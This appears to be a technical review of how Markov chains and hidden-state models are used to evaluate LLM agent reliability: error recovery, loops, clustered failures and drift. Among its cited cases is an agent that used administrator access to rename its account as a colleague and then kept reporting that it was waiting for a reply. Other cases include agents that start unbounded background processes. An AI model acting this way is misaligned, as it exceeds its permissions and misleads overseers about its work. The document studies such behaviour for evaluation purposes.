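$$I-Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.06\\-0.5&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}17.5&1.5\\12.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A run that starts in "working" spends an average of 17.5 steps there and 1.5 steps in "error". Only working steps lead directly to success, each with probability 0.03, so the probability of eventual success is 17.5 × 0.03 = 52.5%.

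The chain also provides information that a success rate alone does not. By step 20, 35% of runs have succeeded and 34% are still going, and about half of those still going would succeed with more time. If engineers raised the chance of returning from an error from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowered the chance of failure by the same amount, the share of runs that eventually succeed would rise to 61.8%. An evaluator can calculate this without running the agent again, as long as the change doesn't affect the other probabilities.

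If the evaluator instead counts every error as permanent, a run succeeds only if it finishes before its first error. At each step, the agent has a 0.10 probability of leaving the "working" state, including a 0.03 probability of moving to success, so the estimated success rate falls to 0.03/0.10, or 30%.

Now suppose the agent recovers from a first error as before but never from a second, after which it stays in "error" with probability 0.3 per step and otherwise fails. It gets back to work after the first error with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%, so its probability of eventual success is

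$$0.3+0.6\times\frac{0.5}{0.7}\times0.3=42.9\%.$$

A chain whose only temporary states are "working" and "error" cannot represent this effect of history, because it gives every error the same chance of recovery.

An evaluator who fitted such a chain to this agent's logs might not notice, because the chain would still give 42.9%. The same happens with any agent. Let $v$ be the average number of visits to each state per run in the logs, and let $e$ mark the starting state. Every visit except the first follows a counted transition, so

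$$v=e+v\hat Q,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad v=e\hat N,$$

and $v\hat R_\oplus$ is simply the share of logged runs that succeeded. If all the runs have finished and the counts are unsmoothed, the chain returns the success rate that the evaluator could have got by counting successes. Agreement on this number is therefore no evidence that the agent is Markov.

The mistakes show up in forecasts for runs already under way. For a run that has recovered from one error, the fitted chain predicts a 42.9% chance of success, when the true chance is 30%. For a run in its second error, it predicts a 21% chance, when the true chance is zero. A supervisor who used the chain to decide which runs to stop would be too optimistic about runs that have already recovered from an error.

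### What the two checks miss

TraceToChain's first check compares the chain with a second-order one, in which the next state depends on the last two states. A second-order chain always fits at least as well, so the check uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood, $k$ for the number of free probabilities and subscripts for the order,

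$$\Delta=-2(\ell_2-\ell_1)+2(k_2-k_1).$$

The first-order chain passes if $\Delta>0$. With six labels, the second-order chain has 210 more free probabilities, so it is preferred only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 210. With few logs, the first-order chain can pass simply because there is too little data for the gain to exceed 210.

The second check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of success times. Among successful runs, it compares the share finished by each step with the share the chain predicts, and rejects the chain if the largest gap is too big to be due to chance.

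*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports tests of both checks on simulated traces. The combined procedure accepted all 30 sets from a first-order chain. Of 15 sets from a second-order chain, the AIC check rejected all and the test of success times rejected none. Passing the test of success times alone is therefore weak evidence that a process is memoryless. The second-order sets were also easy for the AIC check to reject, since $\Delta$ lay between −1540 and −1310, far from the threshold, so the check might miss weaker memory.

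The agent that never recovers from a second error would usually pass both checks. The label sequence "working, error" is the same for a first error and a second, and this agent is as likely to stay in one as in the other, so the last two labels predict the next one no better than the last label alone. Its success times also stay within about 3 percentage points of the predicted curve, a gap that a test on a few hundred runs would rarely detect. Adding a separate state for "working after an earlier error" would make the chain exact, but the evaluator must first suspect that an earlier error affects recovery.

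The test of success times also leaves out failed runs, which matter most for safety, and it seems too lenient. In the final validation, TraceToChain fitted chains to seven sets of traces, and the test compared each chain with held-out runs. Under a correct model, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, but six of the seven exceeded 0.98. One likely reason is that step counts take only a few distinct values, which makes this test reject too rarely.

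In that validation, the predicted share of runs that succeed by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. But the traces came from simulated absorbing chains with some noise added, even though the seven sets are named after agent designs such as ReAct and AutoGPT. The result shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, not that real agent traces are Markov. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves tests on real benchmark runs to future work.

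### Chains fitted to real traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, used twelve public data sets, nearly all of them from real agents. Their state is simply the agent's last logged action, which gives 7 to 43 states. They measured how uncertain the next action remains, in bits, when a forecaster knows the last few actions:

| Data set | No history | Last action | Last two | Last three |
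|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The last action provides most of the predictive information, but for SWE-agent, also knowing the action before it removes a quarter of the remaining uncertainty. The small rise for Mind2Web is probably an artifact of limited data. Over the roughly 110,000 steps in the 2,000 SWE-agent runs, a gain of 0.26 bits per step would lower AIC by about 40,000 before the penalty for extra parameters. That penalty would be about 25,000 if every possible combination of the 24 actions were counted. TraceToChain's first check would therefore probably reject a first-order chain with these labels.

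Conversations show a similar pattern. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that whether a model repeats a behavior depends mostly on the previous turn, but also somewhat on earlier turns.

Rejecting the chain doesn't show how much the extra memory matters. Cho and colleagues' failure predictor did slightly worse on average when they gave it features based on the last two actions. They scored predictors by the probability that a randomly chosen failing run ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On SWE-agent, a predictor that compared how well each run fit a chain built from successes and one built from failures scored only 0.63. Adding details such as message lengths and error rates within each state raised the score to 0.81. So for forecasting failure, the labels may fall short mainly because they omit information about the current step, rather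 than about earlier ones.

Cho and colleagues also tested a method closer to TraceToChain's, which fits a Markov chain and calculates the chance of reaching a bad state. Even after they picked its best result from 20 settings, it averaged 0.64 across five data sets, compared with 0.82 for their richer features. The method was designed for states that experts define by hand, and these logs have no such definitions.

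Even a good score may reflect the task's difficulty rather than what the agent did during the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that scores 0.84 on coding tasks using only a description of each task. A chain fitted to all tasks together can therefore rank runs well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. It can also fail the AIC check because earlier labels carry information about the task's difficulty, even if history has no effect on the agent.

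### Errors that agents recover from

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a released run that shows why "failure" needs a more careful definition. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the task had failed, the agent was still reporting that it was waiting and showed no sign of stopping, and the company's user directory was still wrong. A model with a single absorbing "failure" state doesn't distinguish these three outcomes. Someone can assign the task again, and a message can end the waiting, but neither restores the account.

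Most errors are not permanent failures. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using desktop software and websites. The agents recovered from 725 (52%) without help. Three agents on desktop tasks each recovered from 46% to 66% of their errors, while a GPT-5 agent on web tasks recovered from 33%. The web logs had no screenshots, so annotators may have missed some of that agent's recoveries. Errors still unresolved when a log ended were counted as unrecovered, which also lowers these figures.

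An agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. Duan and colleagues report that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. An error that persists to the end therefore doesn't always prevent success. Cho and colleagues found that SWE-agent runs in eight states typical of failure returned to a path typical of success within two steps 95.7% of the time, yet 84% of all runs in that data set failed.

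Runs that contain an error can succeed less often than other runs even if errors do not damage later behavior. In the worked example, every error is equally recoverable, yet 37.5% of runs with at least one error succeed, compared with 75% of runs without one. This happens because runs that succeed early have fewer chances to make an error, and each error carries its own risk of failure. Harder tasks can widen the gap by causing more errors and making success less likely. These effects could contribute to the gap in *The Cost of Failure* (2026), where a small vision-language model succeeded in 16.2% of runs with an error and 73.8% of runs without one. They could also contribute to the SWE-agent results cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where an attempt to edit code eventually succeeds 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit has failed.

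A better test of permanence is to restart an agent from the middle of a failed run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* for 47 failed runs of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, on coding tasks it could sometimes solve. They restored the files and conversation exactly as they had been at different steps, then let the agent continue repeatedly from each step to estimate its chance of success there. They used an average of 331 continuations per run.

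All 47 failed runs had a point after which the chance of success stayed below 15%, with 95% confidence at each step. Every failed run must have such a point, because its chance of success is zero at the end, so the point's position is more informative than its existence. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop in the chance of success, which typically came just over a quarter of the way through the run. Many runs were effectively lost long before they ended. Only two of the 47 showed a clear recovery, but this isn't a recovery rate, because the sample excluded runs that recovered and went on to succeed.

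The first visible mistake in these runs was often not the point where the task was lost. Four OpenAI models read the logs and marked the first mistake in each. Shen and colleagues then tested the 95 distinct steps they had marked. The chance of success did not drop at 64 of them, and it dropped by 20 points or more at only four. Some of the 64 mistakes were harmless, but others came after the task was already lost. An evaluator who treated the first visible mistake as entry into an absorbing failure state would often put the failure at the wrong step.

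The loss was also partly specific to the run. Restarting the task with only the remaining steps succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. A chain could represent a restart as a transition from a lost run back to "working", provided that someone also resets the files. The 100-step limit also caused part of the permanence, since 31% of the continuations ran out of steps.

The chance of recovery also depends on the software around the model. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models, varying where an error message appears in the conversation and how the software presents it. They found that the same message can lead to different next actions. The best combination of placement and presentation raised success on one benchmark's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It brought no measurable gain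 on a second benchmark, which included silent data corruption. A return probability estimated with one version of the software may therefore not hold for another.

Treating recoverable errors as permanent makes an agent look less capable than it is. An underestimate is cautious when the task is useful work, but dangerous when the task is harmful, such as a network intrusion.

### Loops and mistakes that persist

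Some errors are permanent only because nothing prompts the agent to correct them. For example, partway through each run of its ledger task, Serval replaced the record count in Qwen3-8B's last answer with a number 10 too high. The model went on counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. In a second set of 20 runs, a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, and the model returned to the true count after one or two steps in every run.

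In a chain fitted to the first set, "wrong count" would be an absorbing state, one that no run leaves. In the second set, runs leave it almost at once. Because recovery depends on the environment, an evaluator has to test it with whatever reminders the deployed system will have.

Reminding the model once was less reliable. In a related experiment, irrelevant text before each message caused the counting errors, and Serval gave a single reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never returned to the true count, one returned only briefly, four returned but later went wrong again, and four returned and stayed correct to the end. In the remaining run, the error came too late to tell whether the reminder worked. When the reminder came before every message, none of the 20 runs made a counting error. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, so the reminder's content or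 wording mattered. The experimenter always knew the true count, but a deployed system may have no source for it.

Loops can trap an agent in a similar way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recounts that in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens, every tested model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repeated loops. Cho and colleagues found two main groups among 1,666 failed SWE-agent runs. In 44%, the agent was stuck in a loop of edits for an average of 99 steps, while in the others it gave up or submitted a wrong answer after about 29 steps.

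How often agents escape loops depends heavily on the task. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models must get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. On easy pairs, Gemini 3 Pro entered a loop in 13% of tasks and recovered from 62% of those loops. On hard pairs, the best recovery rate of any model was 12%, and most were close to zero. A Markov chain with one "looping" state, fitted mainly to easy pairs, would badly overestimate the chance of escape on hard pairs.

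Blocking a repeated action doesn't necessarily end a loop. In about 70% of coding tasks in *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made, whether or not the software refused repeated calls. Training the agent on examples in which it eventually escaped a loop cut this to 13.6%.

A repeated action doesn't always mean that an agent is trapped. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on data tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more. But some agents mostly repeated actions to check results they still had, and others to fetch information that the software had dropped from their context. Labeling every repeat as stuck would mix these cases with real traps and overestimate the chance of escaping a trap.

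Software often ends a loop before the agent does. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual limits on turns, time, retries and money, without which a loop can continue indefinitely. Counting a run stopped by a limit as a failure is right for a deployment with the same limit, but it understates what the agent could do with more steps. In the worked example, a limit of 20 steps would lower the success rate from 52.5% to 35%.

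TraceToChain can instead treat such a run as incomplete, counting its steps but not recording a failure. This is reasonable if the agent was making progress. If the agent was trapped, fitting the chain this way assumes that it would eventually have left the loop the same way as other runs that visited that state.

The smoothing makes the estimate even more optimistic. Suppose a chain has five temporary states, and the logs contain 500 steps in one of them, each followed by another step in the same state. Because TraceToChain adds 1 to every count, the estimated chance of leaving is 6/507 per step. In the fitted chain, agents leave this state after about 85 steps on average, and one departure in six leads directly to success, although no agent in the logs ever left it.

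The recorded ending of a run can also come from software rather than from an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An evaluator using an absorbing chain would attribute these failures to whatever state came last in the log, and might then try to fix the wrong part of the system.

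### Effects that outlast the run

The renamed account differs from a failed task or a loop because ending the run or restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't change the name back. An administrator could still do so, so the renaming is persistent but not strictly irreversible. The message to the wrong colleague is closer to irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget reading it. The damage in this simulation was trivial, but with real employees, renaming an account could lock someone out, and sending a message to the wrong person could disclose a secret.

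Rolling an agent back can add to the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that, in current frameworks, a restored agent may repeat actions that had already taken effect, including payments. In its study of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These judgments came from a language model reading the logs, not from actual restarts.

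A successful task can also have lasting effects. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of deployed agents with access to email, chat and files, found that the agents readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process could keep using resources after the request was complete. A chain with an absorbing success state models nothing after that point, so it misses any harm the process causes later.

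An evaluator should therefore record harm separately from the outcome of the task, and keep the record once it is set. Suppose that each step in "error" in the worked example carries a 2% chance of irreversible damage, for instance because the agent deletes files while trying to fix the problem, and that the run otherwise continues as before. The probability that a run starting in "error" causes damage satisfies

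$$h_E=0.02+0.98\,(0.5\,h_W+0.3\,h_E),\qquad h_W=0.6\,h_E,$$

where $h_W$ is the same probability for a run that starts in "working". This gives $h_W=2.9\%$. From "error", the agent still has a 37.5% chance of completing the task, so more than a third of the damaging runs end as successes. An evaluator who looked for damage only in failed runs would miss them.

Treating errors as permanent is also dangerous here, because it makes the agent look safer as well as less useful. If the evaluator's model ends each run at its first error, 60% of runs spend one step in "error" and the rest spend none, so the estimated chance of damage drops to 1.2%. The actual agent keeps trying to recover and later makes further errors, so its exposure is more than twice as great.

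If a harm is permanent, modeling it as an absorbing state is correct for estimating whether it ever happens, and the cumulative risk grows each time a deployment repeats the exposure. The usual mistake is to let a later success, a restart or a new session move the chain out of the harm state. The chain then represents a company that has permanently lost its files as if it had never lost them.

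## Dependence between tasks in one session

A user may give a chatbot dozens of tasks in one conversation, and an agent that keeps its context may work through hundreds. An absorbing chain ends when the task does, but the context carries over, so whatever made one task fail can also affect the next. Failures then cluster, and an evaluator who treats 1,000 tasks from one session as 1,000 independent tests will overestimate how much evidence they provide.

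### Effective sample size

The simplest model of clustering is a two-state Markov chain in which the chance of failure depends only on how the previous task went. Let $a$ be the chance of failure after a success and $b$ the chance after a failure. The long-run failure rate $\theta$ and the correlation $\rho$ between neighboring outcomes are

$$\theta=\frac{a}{1-b+a},\qquad \rho=b-a.$$

Outcomes $k$ tasks apart have correlation $\rho^k$. Adding up these correlations gives the variance of the failure rate observed over a large number $n$ of tasks:

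$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho^k\right)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Independent tasks would have the same variance if there were only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

of them. This is the *effective sample size*. With $\rho=0.5$, 1,000 tasks count as about 333.

Suppose that 10% of tasks fail and $\rho=0.5$. A task then fails 55% of the time after a failure and 5% of the time after a success, so the 100 failures expected in 1,000 tasks occur in about 45 clusters. The observed failure rate is still right on average, but its 95% margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the tasks were independent.

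A session with no failures needs a different correction. In this model, the probability of no failures in 1,000 tasks is close to $e^{-1000\,\theta(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho=0.5$, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after such a session is therefore 0.6%, twice the limit for independent tasks. But the evaluator can't tell whether failures cluster without seeing any, so the value of $\rho$ has to come from another source.

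*Old Habits Die Hard* fitted two-state chains to conversations in which three open models answered one question after another. The table shows the average correlation for each behavior, with two data sets per behavior, and the effective sample size that correlation would imply.

| Behavior | Correlation between neighboring answers | 1,000 answers count as about |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.12 and 0.13 | 790 and 770 |
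| Sycophancy | 0.14 and 0.33 | 750 and 500 |
| Refusal | 0.57 and 0.59 | 270 and 260 |

Refusal is the most relevant to safety and has by far the strongest correlation. But the correlation may come from the questions rather than the conversation, because the researchers ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before. A model that refuses one request for help with a weapon would probably refuse a similar request in a fresh session. The researchers found less carryover when they shuffled the questions, but this fits both explanations, since a model might carry a habit over only within a topic. Asking the same questions in the same order, each in a fresh session, would be a clearer test. Any correlation that remained would come from the questions, and an evaluator could reduce it by covering more topics. If the correlation came from the conversation, the evaluator would need more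 sessions.

### Clustered failures in software testing

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) derives conservative bounds for such cases and cites two explanations that Lorenzo Strigini gave in 1996. A failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next run more likely to fail, or the program's environment may become steadily more demanding. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop gives evidence that the inputs that trigger a fault can form connected regions. A control system receives similar inputs from one moment to the next, so once it enters such a region, it tends to keep failing. Of these causes, only the corrupted state results from the program's own history, while in the other cases successive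 failures have a common cause outside the program.

In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) explain that ignoring correlation between test runs makes estimates of the failure rate too optimistic, as with the upper limit from a clean session. Ignoring correlation in use makes forecasts of failure-free operation too pessimistic. In the example with a 10% failure rate, the chance that 20 tasks in a row succeed is 12% under independence but 34% with $\rho=0.5$, because failures cluster. If tasks are correlated both in testing and in use, a forecast that assumes independence can err in either direction.

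*Failure correlation in software reliability models* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) developed a framework for dependent runs. Its companion paper, *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (2000), concludes that assuming independence is optimistic if failures cluster. For a fixed chance of failure after a success, clustering multiplies the mean time between failures by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive runs. If that chance is 5%, independent failures are 20 tasks apart on average, but failures with $\rho=0.5$ are only 10 apart. If an evaluator instead measures the overall failure rate, the mean gap is one divided by that rate, whether or not failures cluster. The independence assumption is therefore risky for an evaluator who stops each test session at its first failure, because such tests measure only the failure rate after successes and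 miss the later failures in each cluster, including any that self-conditioning causes.

Strigini and Littlewood recommend making each test run long enough that successive runs are independent in real use, for instance a whole phase of a space mission. For a chatbot, a test run could be a whole session. Suppose that 20 sessions of 50 tasks contain ten failures, all in two sessions. An evaluator who treated the tasks as independent would expect 39% of sessions to contain a failure, but only 10% do. What to count also depends on the harm. If a spacecraft loses one photograph with each failure, the overall failure rate matters, but if the first failure ends the mission, only the rate at which new clusters of failures begin matters.

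Failures can cluster even when one run doesn't affect the next. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, ran the test suites of three programs, each in its original order and in 30 random orders. In the original order, Indent, which formats C code, failed 41% of tests that followed a failure and 13% of those that followed a success. For the GCC compiler, the last three outcomes all helped predict the next one. But no test's outcome changed when the order changed, and in the random orders the outcomes looked independent. The failures had clustered because developers tend to put similar tests next to each other.

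A language model in a continuing session keeps earlier text that affects its later answers, whereas the programs in that study kept nothing that affected the next test. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same science questions with different material before them. GPT-4o's accuracy was 52% with no earlier context, 45% after about 4,000 tokens of unrelated chat and 46% after 64,000. Some of the largest losses shrank when the researchers repeated the instructions just before the final question. Gemini Flash fell from 48% to 13% after a long series of questions on other subjects, but scored 44% with the instructions repeated. These models are now old, and lower accuracy doesn't show that failures cluster. If a long context makes every task equally more likely to fail, the failures can still be independent of one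 another.

### A hidden interaction state

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues model clustering in language-model sessions with a hidden Markov model. They assume that a session is always in one of $K$ *interaction states*, which nobody observes directly. From one task to the next, the session moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $A_{ss'}$, and a task succeeds with a probability $\theta_s$ that depends on the state. (They estimate a separate $\theta_s$ for each benchmark and average them according to expected use.) The chance of $n$ successes in a row, starting in state $s$, is then

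$$R_s(1)=\theta_s,\qquad R_s(n)=\theta_s\sum_{s'}A_{ss'}\,R_{s'}(n-1).$$

For all $n$ tasks to succeed, the current task must succeed, and the remaining $n-1$ tasks must then succeed from the session's next state. Averaging over the possible starting states gives the forecast for a session.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each completed one continuous session of reasoning tasks and one of coding tasks, with the full conversation kept in context. The reasoning session began with yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, then moved to reading comprehension from RACE-H. The coding session began with data-science problems from DS-1000, then moved to Python problems from MBPP. The answers were scored for correctness, not harm.

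For Claude's reasoning session, they fitted three states. The last two columns follow from the fitted values.

| State | Success rate | Chance of staying for the next task | Average stay, in tasks | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 45 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 21 | 4% |

If these values are right, knowing the current state matters a lot. Over a long session, the fitted model succeeds on 69% of tasks. Ten independent tasks with that success rate would all succeed 2.5% of the time, but the fitted model produces ten successes in a row 26% of the time, mostly while in state 1.

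The formula for effective sample size also fails here, because it assumes that the correlation at distance $k$ is $\rho^k$. In the fitted model, neighboring outcomes have a correlation of 0.43, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 400 for 1,000 tasks. But the states last so long that the correlation falls by only 5% to 8% with each further task, and adding up the actual correlations gives about 66. An evaluator who checks only the correlation between neighboring tasks could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a persistent hidden condition.

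The fitted values may be unreliable, however. They imply a long-run success rate of 69%, while the reported estimate for the next task is 89%. A session that ended in state 1 would have a better-than-average chance on its next task, but the estimate was still 89% after the researchers shuffled the outcomes, which should make the final state uninformative. The discrepancy may arise because the session spent little time in states 2 and 3, so the data barely constrain their transition probabilities.

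Forecasts for new sessions are also weak because the model assumes that a session is equally likely to start in each state. With these values, that assumption gives the first task only a 59% chance of success. The data can't correct the assumption, because they include only one session, and so only one first task, per model and domain.

### Whether the sessions show dependence

For Claude's reasoning tasks, the hidden-state model gave a wider interval for the success rate than a model with independent outcomes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident. The effective sample size shows that this is correct in principle, but their sessions provide little evidence of such dependence.

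To choose the number of states, they fitted each model to the first 70% of a session and scored its predictions for the rest. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcomes, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Session | One state | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.215 |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −23.047 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.203 | −70.379 |
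| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | −25.363 |

A model with one state treats outcomes as independent once the type of task is known. It predicted best in two of the four sessions, and adding states brought only tiny gains in the other two. For Claude's reasoning tasks, the three-state model made the actual outcomes only 1.24 times as probable as the one-state model did. In a simulated session with strong dependence, the hidden-state model improved the score by 20.9, which makes the outcomes about a billion times as probable. The simulated session was probably longer, but the gain was still about ten times as large relative to the size of the scores.

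Another check is to shuffle the recorded outcomes, which removes any dependence on order. If dependence had made the interval wide, shuffling should have narrowed it. For Claude's reasoning tasks, the interval's width was 0.218 in the original order, 0.228 after a full shuffle, and 0.205 after a shuffle of whole blocks of tasks. The researchers kept three states in every case, so the width may come mainly from that choice.

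Their simulations point the same way. They generated one data set with dependence and one without, and fitted both models to each:

| Simulated outcomes | Interval width, hidden-state model | Interval width, independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 0.162 | 0.024 |
| Independent | 0.146 | 0.026 |

The hidden-state model's interval was more than five times as wide as the independent model's even when the outcomes were independent, so a wide interval is not by itself evidence of dependence. The hidden-state model estimates more unknown quantities. It also forecasts the next task given the session's uncertain current state, while the independent model estimates one success rate for the whole session.

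A narrow interval also does not prove that a model is overconfident. On the dependent data, the independent model's estimate was off by 0.0075, less than half the width of its interval, so the interval probably still contained the true value. Showing overconfidence would require simulating many sessions and counting how often each model's 95% interval contains the true value.

For a more direct test, an evaluator could also use the recorded sessions to count how often one failure immediately follows another. The evaluator could then shuffle the outcomes within each benchmark thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces at least as many such pairs. Shuffling within benchmarks prevents differences in their difficulty from looking like dependence. Because hidden states can last for dozens of tasks, the evaluator should also count pairs of failures that are further apart.

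Even a clear result from shuffling recorded outcomes would not show that earlier tasks affected later ones, because shuffling does not change the answers. Similar neighboring questions could produce the same pattern, as in Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's test suites. To test for an effect of history, an evaluator would have to rerun the tasks in new orders, several times per order, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

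### Testing whether the transition probabilities stay constant

The hidden-state model still assumes constant transition probabilities. If every session starts in a good state, accuracy falls during the session even under constant probabilities, as with the agents that start on task and sometimes get stuck, so a decline in accuracy would not refute the assumption. An evaluator needs to compare transitions at different points in the session, for instance by checking whether sessions in the good state are more likely to leave it after task 200 than before.

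One session contains too few transitions to test whether their probabilities change during it. With the values fitted to Claude's reasoning session, the state changes about once every 26 tasks, so 300 tasks would contain about 11 changes, divided among six kinds. Suppose the chance of leaving state 1 doubles from 2.2% to 4.4% halfway through a session. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an evaluator would need about 1,100 tasks in state 1 from each half if the states were visible, and more if they had to be inferred from successes and failures.

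Evaluators also need to vary the order of tasks between sessions. In the sessions with Claude and GPT-5.2, the two benchmarks always came in the same order, so a change during the session could come from either the new benchmark or the longer context. If each task appears early in some sessions and late in others, evaluators can fit one transition matrix to the early parts and another to the late parts, then check on new sessions whether two matrices predict better than one. If bad states become more common or last longer as sessions go on, even a large number of short test sessions will underestimate the failure rate in long ones.

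## Estimates of drift within a run

An agent that works for hundreds of turns may move away from its assigned goal or its usual conduct along the way. Researchers call this movement drift. A forecast for long deployments depends on whether drift keeps accumulating or settles at some level. If $D_t$ is the size of the departure at turn $t$, the simplest model of accumulation is

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+c+\eta_t,$$

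where $c$ is the average increase per turn and $\eta_t$ is random noise. With $c=0$ this is a random walk, which has no preferred direction but still tends to end up further from its starting point the longer it runs. The simplest model of settling is

$$D_{t+1}-D^*=\lambda\,(D_t-D^*)+\eta_t,\qquad 0\le\lambda<1,$$

where $D^*$ is the level and $\lambda$ is the share of any deviation that survives to the next turn. Both models are Markov and time-homogeneous in $D_t$, yet their long-run forecasts are completely different.

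A short test may not distinguish drift that levels off from drift that keeps accumulating. With $\lambda=0.99$ and $D^*=1$, a run that starts at zero has an expected drift of 0.096 after ten turns and 0.182 after twenty, so the growth looks almost linear. An evaluator who extrapolated linearly from the first ten turns would predict a drift of 9.6 after 1,000 turns, when the true value is about 1. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Slow accumulation can look flat in a short, noisy test, and an evaluator who concludes that the drift has levelled off will expect a long deployment to be as safe as the test.

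Some work assumes one of the two patterns. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines drift by a continuous-time version of the settling model, with a natural drift rate $\alpha$ and a recovery rate $\gamma$. Drift then averages $\alpha/\gamma$ in the long run, so its expected value stays below 1 indefinitely if $\gamma>\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the long-run average is 0.5. If a growing context raised $\alpha$ to 0.3, the average would be 1.5, but the guarantee assumes that this never happens. In *Agent Drift* (2026), by contrast, drift accelerates in simulated workflows. A stability index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after 300 interactions. These figures illustrate the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements of real agents.

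### Divergence from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift in language models and concluded that it settles. At each turn they gave the same conversation to a test model and to GPT-4.1, which also received the original goal. They then compared the two models' probabilities for the next tokens, $q_t$ and $p_t$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

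$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t),$$

which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while each new message asked for something that conflicted with these rules, such as a personal anecdote. These runs had eight turns, with reminders of the rules at turns 3 and 6. In the other task, the test models played customers of a shop or an airline in the τ-bench benchmark. These runs lasted about ten turns, with reminders at turns 4 and 7.

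Divergence fluctuated but did not climb steadily. On τ-bench it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9 for three open models, and reminders lowered it by 6% to 12%. A language model also rated how well the simulated customers kept to their goals, and its average rating was about 2.8 out of 5 without reminders and 3.4 with them.

To explain this, Dongre and colleagues proposed the recurrence

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t,$$

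where $g_t$ is a systematic tendency, $\eta_t$ is noise of at most $\epsilon$ in size, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g_t$ pulls high values down and low values up, it acts as a restoring force. They tested for such a force by regressing the change in divergence on its current level,

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t+\text{noise},$$

and estimated the equilibrium as $-a/b$, the level at which the expected change is zero. A negative slope $b$ was their evidence for the restoring force.

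| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Estimated equilibrium | Rank correlation of level and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | −0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | −0.82 |

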